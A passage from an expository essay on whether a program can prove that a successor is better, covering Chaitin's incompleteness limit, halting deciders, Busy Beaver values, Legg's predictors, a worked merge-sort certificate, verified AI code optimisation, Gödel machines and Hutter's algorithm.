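Let A(n) be such an ability. Suppose T proves that, for every n, any program with A(n) has complexity greater than n − c, where c is a constant. If T proved that a particular program q has A(n), T would also prove that K(q) > n − c. By the definition of the limit constant L_T, this is possible only if n − c < L_T. So when n ≥ L_T + c, T cannot prove that any particular program has A(n).

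If L_T is 10,000, as in the earlier examples, and c is 500, then T cannot prove that any specific program has the ability at level 10,500 or above, however large the program is. Such programs may still exist, and T may even prove that they do. The argument assumes only that T is consistent, because it uses only T's theorems and Chaitin's limit.

T has to prove the link between the ability and complexity; it isn't enough for the link to be true. Suppose x is a record of 20,000 coin tosses and the ability is printing x. Any program with this ability almost certainly has a complexity close to 20,000 bits. T can certify that q prints x by running q, but this doesn't prove that q is complex, because T cannot prove that x is complex. Similarly, a program that recalls the contents of a large library probably has to be complex, but T can certify what it recalls without proving that it is complex.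 Premise 2 can therefore fail even where better programs are more complex.

### Deciding which programs halt

A halting decider for level n takes any program of up to n bits and correctly outputs whether it halts. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* uses a version of the Berry paradox to explain why no program substantially shorter than n bits can do this.

Suppose r is such a decider. We can use r to find all the programs of n bits or fewer that halt, run them, and print the smallest positive whole number that none of them prints. This number has complexity greater than n. But r, n and some fixed instructions are enough to describe it, which takes at most K(r) + 2 log₂ n + c bits. So K(r) is greater than n − 2 log₂ n − c. For large n, the logarithmic term is small compared with n. This argument can be carried out in any T that contains Peano arithmetic.

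Deciders of about this size do exist. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. A program that contains h can run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have halted. The remaining programs never halt. Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, it fits into n + 1 bits, and the whole decider takes a constant number of bits more than n.

T can prove that one of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible values of h gives a correct decider, but for large n it cannot prove which one. If the stored value is too high, the decider runs forever. If it is too low, the decider stops too early and gives the wrong answer for at least one program that halts.

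For very small programs, people have found the proofs. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) shows that every five-state Turing machine that halts on a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps. The proof required a computer to analyse 181,385,789 machines. The bound gives us a certified decider for these machines, which runs a machine for 47,176,870 steps and outputs "never halts" if it is still running.

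Nobody has such a number for six states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding it would require determining whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture (a question about repeating a simple arithmetic rule). The Antihydra problem was still unsolved in November 2026. With more states, deciders would have to settle many more questions of this kind. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* mentions a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 15-state machine that encodes a conjecture by Paul Erdős.

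A decider for 215-state machines would have to settle whether set theory is consistent, because the 215-state record machine from October 2026 halts only if set theory is inconsistent. BusyBeaverWiki reports Oscar Cunningham's observation that Peano arithmetic, together with the true value of the longest run for 215 states, proves that set theory is consistent. The proof consists of running the record machine for that many steps and seeing that it has not halted. Therefore, if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove this value.

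### Printing the bits of Ω

The first n bits of the halting probability Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt, so a program that prints them needs only a few more instructions to become a halting decider. The printing program's complexity is therefore also at least about n. By the general pattern, when n is large, T cannot prove that any particular program prints the first n bits of Ω.

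A theory cannot get around this limit by proving scattered bits of Ω one at a time. Solovay (1999), in *A version of Ω for which ZFC can not predict a single bit*, gives a bound that Chaitin proved. If a theory T is 1-consistent (never wrong when it proves that a program halts), then it can determine at most H(T) + C bits of Ω, where H(T) is the complexity of T's theorems about arithmetic and C depends only on the programming language. Chaitin calculated that C is 15,328 for a version of LISP.

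The comparison of theorems with pounds of axioms holds in one direction here. Chaitin (2010) states in a footnote to *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* that a theory needs a complexity of at least n − c to determine n bits of Ω. The converse fails, as it did for lower bounds on complexity, because a theory can be that complex without determining n bits.

How many bits T can determine also depends on the language. Solovay constructs a language in which T cannot determine any. Programs that begin with 0 run as they would in an ordinary language. Programs that begin with 1 search T for a theorem of the form "digit n of Ω is k", where Ω is the halting probability of the new language. If they find one, it is true only if Ω lies in certain ranges. For each range, a program waits until the total probability of the programs that have halted so far enters that range,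 and then halts. This adds just enough to push Ω out of the range, so the theorem is false. A 1-consistent T therefore proves no such theorem.

*Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness* (Calude, 2002) extends the construction to every value that Ω can take in any language. If standard set theory proves only true statements about arithmetic, then each value is the Ω of some language for which set theory can determine at most the opening run of 1s. For a value that begins 0.110, that is at most the first two bits.

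### Naming a very large number

Let BB(n) be the largest whole number that any program of n bits or fewer prints. If r prints a number M larger than BB(n), no program of n bits or fewer prints M, so K(M) is greater than n. Since r prints M, K(r) is greater than n − c. T can prove this implication in a few lines. So when n is L_T + c or more, T cannot prove that any particular program prints a number larger than BB(n).

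But T can easily prove that q prints a larger number than p. If p prints a number and halts, q can run p and print 2 raised to the power of the result. T cannot prove the much stronger claim that q prints a larger number than every program of n bits.

Chaitin uses this ability in metabiology, his mathematical model of evolution. An organism is a program that prints a number, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is any program that turns one organism into another, and a k-bit mutation has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The model applies random mutations one at a time, and a mutant that is fitter than the current organism replaces it.

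Some mutations never finish, and some mutants never print a number. The model therefore relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about halting, to discard them. Chaitin considers three ways of reaching a fitness of about BB(N):

- If each success has to start from scratch, it takes about 2ᴺ mutations, because a mutation that outputs the best N-bit program directly has a probability of roughly 2⁻ᴺ.
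- If someone picks the best mutations in the right order, N are enough.
- If mutations are random but build on earlier successes, it takes roughly N².

For N = 100, these come to about 10³⁰, 100 and 10,000 mutations, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The two faster methods use organisms that contain a lower bound on Ω. Such an organism runs all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that have halted reaches the bound, then prints how many have halted. Mutation number k raises the bound by 2⁻ᵏ. If the new bound is below Ω, the mutant halts and prints a larger number. If it is above Ω, the mutant runs forever and the oracle rejects it. Trying mutations 1 to N in order therefore gives the first N bits of Ω, one for each answer from the oracle. With random mutations, number k comes up about once in every k trials, apart from a logarithmic factor, so getting all N in order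 takes about N² trials.

The organisms become more complex because the oracle supplies information. Chaitin notes that its answers must be incompressible, since otherwise one could compress Ω.

Suppose p uses T instead of the oracle. Whenever q halts and prints a larger number than p, T can prove this from the records of the two runs. So T can prove every improvement in the evolution, even after the organisms' complexity has risen far above L_T. These proofs don't let T prove anything about the organisms' complexity. For large N, T cannot prove that any organism has reached BB(N), and some of the rejected mutants run forever without T being able to prove it.

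Without the oracle, p could still run many mutants in parallel and adopt any that halted with a larger number. It would have no general way to determine whether the others would ever halt, and for large N the runs would take far too long to carry out. Each success would still have a certificate, because the halting run itself proves the result.

### Predicting every sequence up to a given complexity

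Legg's two theorems are the best published support for premise 2 because they concern prediction, which is a more ordinary goal for a program than deciding halting or naming enormous numbers.

A predictor, in Legg's sense, is a program that takes the first k bits of an infinite sequence, always halts, and outputs a guess for the next bit. It learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses. Nobody needs to know when it has made its last wrong guess, and it may use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it out bit by bit.

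A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. Suppose a sequence starts with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. Its complexity is almost certainly close to a million, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it. But when n is large, no simple predictor can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. Legg calls the set of predictors that can learn all of these sequences Pₙ.

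For every predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. We construct it by making each bit the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the earlier bits. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The sequence we get is 101010..., which is very simple. In general, a program that contains the predictor and flips its guesses can write the sequence, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

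Every predictor in Pₙ therefore has complexity of at least about n. A predictor p in Pₙ learns every sequence of complexity n or less, so the sequence that defeats it has complexity greater than n. That sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c.

For this ability, premise 2 can be about either a program's text or its behaviour. Legg measures a predictor's complexity by the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses, which is the complexity of its behaviour. A program's text is always at least about as complex as its behaviour, so the bound applies to both, and it doesn't depend on random padding in the text.

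Legg also shows that Pₙ contains predictors with a complexity of little more than n. The construction resembles the halting decider, except that the predictor contains the number h of programs of up to n bits that write infinite sequences. To guess bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have written k + 1 bits, then copies that bit from the first one whose output agrees with the bits seen so far. For large enough k, only the programs that write infinite sequences reach k + 1 bits, and the first k bits are enough to tell any two of their sequences apart, so all guesses from then on are right. The predictor takes about n + 2 log₂ n + c bits.

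Even learning a single sequence can require a complex predictor. For each n, Legg constructs a sequence of complexity little more than n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He combines all predictors shorter than n bits into one that always follows whichever has made the fewest errors so far, then chooses each term of the sequence to make the combined predictor wrong. Each step therefore adds an error to one of the predictors with the fewest. Since there are only finitely many predictors, all of them make infinitely many errors.

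The second theorem is that, for n above some number m, a formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor is in Pₙ. Legg's proof adapts Chaitin's by having the search program look for a theorem of the form "p is in Pₙ" and print p. If the program finds one, K(p) is at most a constant plus about 2 log₂ n. But every predictor in Pₙ has complexity greater than n − c, which is a contradiction when n is large.

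### Whether consistency is enough

Legg states the second theorem for every consistent system that can express "p is in Pₙ", but the proof as written needs a stronger assumption, that the system proves such statements only when they are true. The proof applies the lower bound on complexity to the p that the search program prints, and this bound holds only if p is in Pₙ. A consistent system can prove false statements of this kind, so the search might print a simple predictor that lacks the ability, and there would be no contradiction.

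It would help to assume that the system is sound for these statements. Of the several such assumptions that Solovay ranks by strength, consistency is the weakest, 1-consistency is next, and soundness for all statements of arithmetic is stronger than both. Solovay shows that if a 1-consistent system proves a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that...", and the condition on x and y is checkable, then the statement is true. The claim that p always halts has this form. But the claim that p learns a sequence has the form "there is a point after which every guess is right", and a 1-consistent system can prove false statements of that form. So 1-consistency is not enough for Legg's proof, but soundness for all statements of arithmetic is.

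The general pattern avoids the problem for any T that contains Peano arithmetic. Such a T can prove the lower bound, because the argument about flipped guesses is elementary. If T proved "p is in Pₙ", it would also prove "K(p) is greater than n − c", whether or not p has the ability. Chaitin's theorem rules this out for every consistent T when n is large. Consistency is therefore enough, except perhaps in systems too weak to prove the lower bound.

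### Sequences that nobody could compute

Legg also shows that the sequences responsible for the second theorem are practically impossible to compute, so the theorem may be less damaging than it looks for a predecessor that has to certify a better predictor.

Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence, however complex, that some program can write within a certain time limit. The program must finish the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all n from some point on. This limit is generous, since it allows more than 10³⁰ steps for the first 100 bits.

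After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It discards any program whose output disagrees with those bits or that has not written bit n + 1. It then guesses the bit n + 1 written by the first remaining program in a fixed order. Once n is large enough, the remaining programs include one that writes the sequence correctly within the step limit. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order, and each can cause at most one more wrong guess, because the predictor then discards it. So the predictor eventually stops making errors.

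This proof is also elementary, so T can certify that the predictor learns every sequence computable within the time limit. The same method works with a much larger limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps. One short program can therefore be certified to learn every sequence that people could actually compute, so premise 2 fails for eventual prediction of those sequences.

The sequence that defeats this predictor at every step also has a short description, but nobody could write much of it. To guess bit n + 1, the predictor takes up to about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps. On a computer that runs 10¹⁸ steps per second, this takes 56 days for bit 41 and about 160,000 years for bit 51. No program can write the sequence within the limit of 2ⁿ steps, because the predictor would then learn it.

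The same numbers show that the predictor is useless in practice. It is only guaranteed to be right eventually, and it may make an enormous number of errors first. A practical predictor has to learn quickly from limited data, and stored knowledge may well help with that. Legg suggests studying how quickly predictors learn, but expects the analysis to be much more difficult. Premise 2 might be true of fast learning in some form, but someone would have to state the ability exactly and show that T can prove it requires complexity. The library example shows that an exact statement does not guarantee such a proof.

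Legg also applies the two theorems to agents that learn from rewards, because such agents have to predict the results of their actions. He concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover extremely powerful agents. The word "discover" is too strong, because someone could write down a predictor in Pₙ, for large n, without having a proof that it belongs there. Experiments would not identify it either, since a predictor could still make errors after any finite number of correct guesses.

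### Why more complexity need not bring more power

*Complexity and Intelligence* argues that, even for these abilities, it would be a mistake to think a program should try to acquire complexity. This is a reply to the claim that a program has to take in outside information to improve itself.

A program that decides halting for all programs of up to n bits has a complexity of at least about n. A closed program cannot print a successor much more complex than itself. So a closed program p cannot print a successor that decides halting for all programs up to a length much greater than K(p). Opponents of self-improvement infer that a program extends its range by becoming more complex, and that it needs outside data to do so.

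Yudkowsky calls this inference a non sequitur. The ability requires high complexity, but adding complexity doesn't necessarily add ability. Swallowing "a bucket of random bits" increases complexity without helping anyone solve mathematical problems.

The construction of the halting decider supports this reply. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ versions of the program, one for each possible value of the stored number. All have the same length and most are about equally complex, but only one is a correct decider. A program that increased its complexity by storing n + 1 random bits would get the right number with probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹.

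Looking for the right number in the outside world doesn't help much either. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes on or off to indicate whether each program halts. An observer who could not already tell which programs halt could not confirm that the light was right, and would have to trust it from the start. In a computable universe, the light could not be right about every program. An observer could check a proof written in the sky, but a closed program with unlimited memory could find the same proof by listing all possible proofs.

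Yudkowsky also points out that complexity sets only an upper bound on ability. A 500-state Turing machine may be able to solve the halting problem for machines of up to about 500 states, but nearly all 500-state machines fall far short of this. Yudkowsky also said that a 500-state machine that solved it for all 50-state machines would be a shock. This was wrong as a statement about which machines exist, because a known construction gives a 500-state machine that solves it for all 100-state machines. When programs are measured in bits, the decider that stores h comes within a constant of the upper bound. But these machines work only because they contain a number that nobody can identify, so their existence is not evidence that a designer could build one.

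A program of low complexity may also have great abilities if it runs for long enough. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, spread across galaxies and do mathematics for trillions of years. Everything they learn is implicit in the 400 bits. The human who wrote the program is far more complex than the simulated civilisation, because specifying one particular brain takes many more than 400 bits. Yet the human is presumably much worse at mathematics. The example assumes that such a short program exists, which nobody has shown.

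The limits in this section would still apply to the civilisation. Someone could send it a 400-bit program and ask whether it halts, and it might never find out. Yudkowsky accepts that a self-improving mind without outside input has a limit of this kind. His example is the Busy Beaver problem, which people have so far solved for five states and which such a mind should not be able to solve for 100.

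## Proving a specific gain

Deciding which programs halt takes a complex program, and T can prove this. Most improvements have no such link to complexity. A better program may be simpler than the one it replaces, or almost exactly as complex.

### Better programs can be simpler

People who replied to Troynikov gave several examples. One compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second stores the ball's starting position, its starting velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. The second program is more accurate and stores much less data.

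Another reply is that the same holds for reasoning in general. An ideal reasoner starts with a probability for every hypothesis and updates these probabilities correctly as it observes the world. A short program can define a close approximation to such a reasoner, since one rule can supply all the starting probabilities. A reasoner that makes arbitrary errors can be far more complex, because describing its behaviour means specifying which errors it makes and when. Similarly, a program that adds correctly takes a few lines. One that gives wrong answers to a million randomly chosen sums has to contain a list of them, so correcting its errors would make it simpler.

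Troynikov's inference holds in one case, when p1 is the shortest program that predicts at least as accurately as p1 does. Any program that predicts better also meets this standard, so it cannot be shorter than p1. Some readers think this is what Troynikov meant. But a predecessor written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest program at its level of accuracy, and if it isn't, a better program may well be shorter.

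A third reply compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. The source code of the two versions differs only in the few characters that give the number of games, so their Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same if the random choices come from the same short seed. The second should play far better, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this because it ignores running time. Anyone with the source code could recreate the stronger version, but at a million games per second the training would take about three million years.

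Even perfect chess is simple in this sense. A program can play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. It gives a final position the value 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then works backwards. Each earlier position gets the highest value that any move leads to if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. The rules of chess and this search fit into a few thousand characters. T can prove by induction on the number of moves left that no strategy guarantees a better result.

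Nobody could run this program, because with about 30 legal moves in a position and 80 moves in a game, it would have to examine about 10¹¹⁸ games. Practical chess programs are longer because they contain methods for finding good moves quickly. A successor will probably improve on them by finding better moves in the same time, or the same moves in less time.

### A faster sort, with its certificate

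To certify a specific gain, p has to state exactly what must stay the same and what must improve, and then prove both. The earlier example of two programs that sort whole numbers is simple enough to work through in full.

```
p(list):
    if the list is empty, return it
    find and remove the smallest item
    return that item, followed by p(the remaining items)

q(list):
    if the list has fewer than two items, return it
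    cut the list into halves A and B, as equal as possible
    return merge(q(A), q(B))

merge(A, B):
    if A or B is empty, return the other
    compare the first items of A and B, and remove the smaller
    return that item, followed by merge(A, B)
```

For example, merging 2, 5 with 3, 4 takes three comparisons. The program compares 2 with 3 and takes the 2, compares 5 with 3 and takes the 3, then compares 5 with 4 and takes the 4. The remaining 5 goes at the end.

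The certificate has to prove two statements:

- For every finite list, q returns the same list as p.
- For every list of four or more items, q makes fewer comparisons than p.

The first statement follows if both programs return the items of the original list in ascending order, because there is only one such arrangement. Two ascending lists that contain the same items both start with the smallest item, so their first items are equal. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining items.

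The program p returns the items in ascending order because each item it removes is no larger than any that remain. It doesn't lose or duplicate any items, since each step moves one item from the old list to the new one.

The proof that q also sorts correctly begins with merging. If A and B are in ascending order, the smaller of their first items is no larger than any other item in either list, so it belongs at the front. The remaining items form a smaller merging problem, so the merge is correct by induction on the number of items. The sort is then correct by induction on the length of the list. Lists of fewer than two items are already in order, and if q sorts all lists shorter than n, it sorts both halves of a list of n items and merges them correctly.

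For the second statement, p needs n − 1 comparisons to find the smallest of n items, then n − 2 for the next, and so on. The total is n(n − 1)/2, which is also the number of pairs among n items.

If the halves A and B have a and b items, merging them takes at most a + b − 1 comparisons, since each comparison puts one item in place and the last item needs none. The pairs in the whole list consist of the pairs within A, the pairs within B, and ab pairs with one item from each. So if q makes at most as many comparisons on each half as there are pairs in it, then q is no worse than p on the whole list as long as a + b − 1 is at most ab. This is always true, because

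ab − (a + b − 1) = (a − 1)(b − 1),

which is never negative. When the list has four or more items, both halves have at least two, so the difference is positive and q makes strictly fewer comparisons. Lists of fewer than two items need no comparisons in either program, which gives the induction its starting point.

This completes the certificate, but the gain for 1,000 items is much larger than the proof requires. The program p makes 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons. The program q merges in ten rounds. The last round produces one list and takes at most 999 comparisons. The round before it produces two lists of 500 and takes at most 2 × 499 = 998. A round that produces k lists takes at most 1,000 − k comparisons, and k doubles from 1 to 512 across the ten rounds, so q makes at most 10,000 − 1,023 = 8,977 comparisons in total.

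| Items | Comparisons by p | Most comparisons by q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 25 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,977 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 18,951,425 |

This proof gives no lower bound on K(q). It is about what two procedures do to lists, and it doesn't involve the other programs that might print the text of q. T could not derive such a bound indirectly from the gain either. If q is 3,000 bits long, T can prove that K(q) is at most slightly more than 3,000, so T would be inconsistent if it could also prove that every program with this gain has complexity above 10,000.

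The size of the program around the sorting routine makes no difference. Suppose p is a ten-megabyte program that uses the slow sort in one place, and q is the same program with merge sort there instead. The only extra fact T has to prove is that the rest of the program depends on the sorted list and not on how long the sorting took. Both programs may have a complexity far above L_T, but the certificate contains no claim about their complexity.

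The speedup from the faster sort grows without limit as the list gets longer. It is a factor of about 56 for a thousand items and more than 26,000 for a million. A defender of premise 2 could still deny that this is a substantial improvement and reserve the word "substantial" for abilities like deciding halting, but the argument would then apply only to those abilities.

### Machine-checked proofs about sorting

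Computers have checked proofs like this one. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) describes a method for proving many versions of merge sort correct in a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. The method also proves that the sort is stable, meaning that equal items keep their original order. Stability matters when sorting customer records by city, for example, but not when sorting whole numbers. The method relies on the observation that a stable merge sort should return the original list unchanged if it joins its lists end to end instead of merging them.

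*Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026) includes proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of them shows that a program can always find the seventh smallest of 16 different numbers with at most 28 comparisons.

Proofs about code that people actually use are harder. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports an attempt on a 66-line merge sort in Rust, which became 328 lines when translated to Lean. An AI agent had 30 minutes to prove that the program returns successfully on every list of 1 to 50,000 numbers, and it failed. It did not have to prove that the result is in order. The proof has to show, among other things, that the merging loops end and that every intermediate sum fits the machine's number format. The proof about p and q avoids such details because it treats lists and numbers as mathematical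 objects.

### AI-improved code

AI agents can already make some programs faster and prove that their output stays the same. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave agents existing Lean functions and asked for faster versions, each with a proof that it returns the same output as the original on every input. The original serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. The agents succeeded for 156 of 189 small functions. Most gains were modest, with a median speedup of about 12 percent over all 189, but a few were very large.

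One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the largest number of items one can keep, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 the answer is 3. The original version tries both keeping and skipping each item, creating 2ⁿ branches for an increasing list of n items. The agent's version works from the end of the list and stores, for each position, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that starts there. It takes about n² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster in the tests.

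The proof was the difficult part because the two versions organise the work so differently. The agent proved a lemma that connects each lookup in the new table to a recursive call in the old program, for every remaining part of the list and every item that might come before it.

Ye and colleagues prove only that the new version gives the same results as the old one. They measure speed on sample inputs, so the claim that the new version is faster rests on tests. Proving correctness and testing speed is probably the right choice, since a mistake about speed usually does less damage than a wrong answer. Tests alone can also be a poor guide to correctness. Ye and colleagues cite an audit of programs for graphics chips that found errors in 39.5 percent of those an automated optimiser had accepted.

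The agents also improved 17 complete applications, which other agents had first translated into Lean from languages such as C and Go. They produced 92 faster functions, each with a proof that it equals the original. By geometric mean, these functions ran 1.86 times as fast as before, but the applications ran only 1.12 times as fast, because they spent much of their time in other code. The applications also remained far slower than the programs they were translated from.

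### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

An AI model recently discovered some algorithms whose correctness and running time have both been proved. They solve 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network. The textbook algorithms take about n² and n³ steps, and decades of improvements left the exponents at 2 and 3. Many results in computer science relied on the assumption that these exponents couldn't be lowered. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

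An internal Anthropic model discovered the main algorithm while working on an employee's request to verify and improve some constructions in cryptography. It did so without human input, in a session with 16 million output tokens. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm.

The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers, but calculates only selected entries of the result. An older method calculates all the entries by repeatedly breaking the multiplication into smaller ones, which gives a branching tree of subproblems. The new algorithm visits only the branches that lead to a wanted entry. Much of the proof shows that different entries share enough branches for this to save time.

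Earlier researchers had shown how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this kind, mainly to argue that the latter must be hard too. With a fast algorithm for those target problems, the same translations make 3SUM and shortest paths easier. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, including the running times.

The gain is certain but very small. Ignoring constant factors, the new algorithm for 3SUM saves a factor of n^0.0008, which is about 1.01 for a million numbers and reaches 2 only when n has 377 digits. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constant factors as enormous, so the textbook algorithm is faster at any practical size. A predecessor should therefore require a proof that covers inputs of the sizes it expects, as the sorting certificate does, and not only sufficiently large ones.

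### The Gödel machine

In these examples, someone chose in advance which program to improve and in what respect. The Gödel machine, described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), instead looks for provable improvements to any part of itself. Its initial program has one part that deals with the environment and another that searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program itself, the costs and rewards of actions, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

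The machine looks for a proof of a "target theorem", which has the form

utility if the machine switches at time t > utility if it does not switch at time t.

Switching means running the rewrite that the search has proposed, while not switching means keeping the current program, which goes on searching. The right-hand side therefore includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. If the inequality is true, waiting for a better rewrite isn't worth it, so Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal.

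Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is not enough to make a certificate trustworthy. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment falsely, and the machine may then carry out a rewrite that makes things worse.

The search runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, instead of listing all proofs. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is smaller for longer techniques. In phase i, the search runs every technique with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps, then undoes its effects. For example, a technique with a probability of 1/1,024 gets its first step in phase 10 and about a million steps in phase 30. If some technique w would find a proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a constant times f/P(w) steps.

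A technique can add a line to a proof only through a fixed set of instructions, which prevent incorrect steps. Another instruction checks whether the last line is a target theorem. If it is, and time t has not yet passed, the machine waits until t and then runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace the entire program, including the proof search.

Some target theorems could be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example, a specific gain like the faster sort, is a change that makes a subroutine of the proof search twice as fast. The machine only has to show that the time saved over its life is worth more than the short time needed to make the change. It can do this without calculating the utility of either choice.

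A provably better successor can also be much simpler. If the machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever as fast as possible forever, it may delete most of its own software, including the proof search.

Schmidhuber also notes that the machine misses improvements whose value it cannot prove from its axioms, and those whose proofs it cannot find with its limited time and memory. For some environments and utility functions, it never proves any target theorem. Schmidhuber traces these limits to Gödel's work and to later results on undecidability, such as Rice's theorem. None of the limits depends on how complex the successor is. In general, nobody knows in advance whether a given program has a provable improvement.

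### Hutter's algorithm

An earlier design by Marcus Hutter searches for exactly the two statements in the sorting certificate, equal output and a limit on running time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts with any program p and an input x, and runs three processes side by side:

- The first gets 10 percent of the computing time. It lists the proofs of T and looks for theorems of the form "q gives the same output as p on every input, and takes at most t(x) steps on input x". It records each such program q with its time limit t.
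- The second also gets 10 percent. It calculates the recorded time limits for the actual input and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- The third gets 80 percent. It runs the program that currently has the lowest limit for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and changes to a better program between runs if there is one. When a run finishes, it prints the result and everything stops.

For every program q and time limit t that the first process can find, the total time is at most

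5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c.

The numbers c and d depend on q, t and the proof, but not on x. For long inputs, the first term usually dominates. The algorithm then takes at most about five times the best provable time limit, even if nobody knows which program achieves it.

Suppose p is the slow sort. The algorithm eventually finds the certificate for merge sort, so on long enough lists its running time is little more than five times the limit proved for merge sort. But c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the formal proof took 10,000 bits, c would be more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the slow sort would finish first on any list that could physically exist.

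The 3SUM result implies that Hutter's algorithm, given the textbook algorithm for 3SUM, runs in time at most a constant times n^1.9992 (on a suitable model of a computer), because the necessary proof exists. This was already true in 2002, but nobody could have known it until someone found the proof.

Hutter also uses the algorithm to show that a fast program doesn't have to be long. The algorithm can be given the shortest program that T can prove equivalent to p as its starting program. The combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than that shortest program, and it satisfies the same kind of time limit as before, with different constants. Apart from those constants, it is as fast as any provable alternative. Longer programs can still be much better in practice because the constants are so large.

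Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that T cannot prove that Hutter's algorithm itself always gives the same output as p. If T were inconsistent, the first process would accept programs that give wrong answers. A proof in T that the algorithm is always right would therefore also prove that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem T cannot prove its own consistency. So p can certify merge sort as a successor, but not the algorithm that would find merge sort.

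Schmidhuber objects that Hutter's proof search is fixed, so the algorithm can never reduce the huge constants in its own running time. The algorithm also spends time looking for programs that are correct on every input, even if only one input matters. A Gödel machine could in principle improve its own proof search and prove only what its goal requires. But it has to find the first such improvement with its original search, which may also take an extremely long time.

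### Shorter, but not provably the shortest

The same kind of proof lets a program certify a shorter version of itself. Suppose p is five million bits long, and a million of those bits are code that never runs. p has to prove in T that removing this code leaves every output unchanged, and then count the bits in both versions. Because p has both texts, comparing their lengths requires no lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity. The successor can look for further reductions in the same way.

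But T cannot prove that a program above a certain length has no shorter version. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, Chaitin (2002) calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language produces the same output. Every string has at least one elegant program. Chaitin shows that a theory cannot prove a program elegant if the program is substantially longer than the one that lists the theory's proofs. Bédard sets essentially the same result as an exercise. Chaitin's proof again uses a short search program, but this one runs the program it finds and prints the result.

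The limit constant gives the same result more directly. Suppose a program of m bits prints x and halts. T can prove this because the program's finite run can be written out as a proof. If T also proved that the program is elegant, it would prove that K(x) is greater than m − 1. By the definition of L_T, m is then at most L_T. If L_T is 10,000, T cannot prove that any program longer than 10,000 bits is elegant, although infinitely many are.

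This also applies to programs that take input, with a slightly higher limit. If p had a description much shorter than its own text, a program could reconstruct p from the description and run it on any input, and that program would be a shorter version of p. So if T proved that p has no shorter version, it would also prove that K(p) is at least the length of p minus a constant. Troynikov's inference holds only when the predecessor is the shortest program at its level of accuracy. Such a program is also the shortest with its own behaviour, so T can never prove that a predecessor longer than the limit meets this condition.

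An elegant program may not be worth having anyway, because there is no limit to how slow it can be. For example, the shortest program that plays like AlphaZero after 10²⁰ training games might repeat all that training before making its first move.

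## When a specific gain cannot be proved

A specific gain can lack a certificate for reasons unrelated to complexity. Sometimes nobody can state the gain exactly. Yampolskiy notes that a new version of a general-purpose program may do better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to call the update an improvement. Choosing a score and a threshold defines "better", but p may still be unable to prove that q reaches the threshold.

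### A faster sort that T cannot certify

Let r be a program that searches the proofs of T for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. Let q be a sorting program that, given a list of n items, first runs r for n steps. If r halts within those steps, q sorts the list by p's slow method. Otherwise it uses merge sort.

If T is consistent, r never halts, so q always uses merge sort and makes fewer comparisons than p on every list of four or more items. But T cannot prove this. If r halted after t steps, q would make the same number of comparisons as p on every list of t or more items. So if T proved that q always makes fewer, it would also prove that r never halts, and therefore prove its own consistency.

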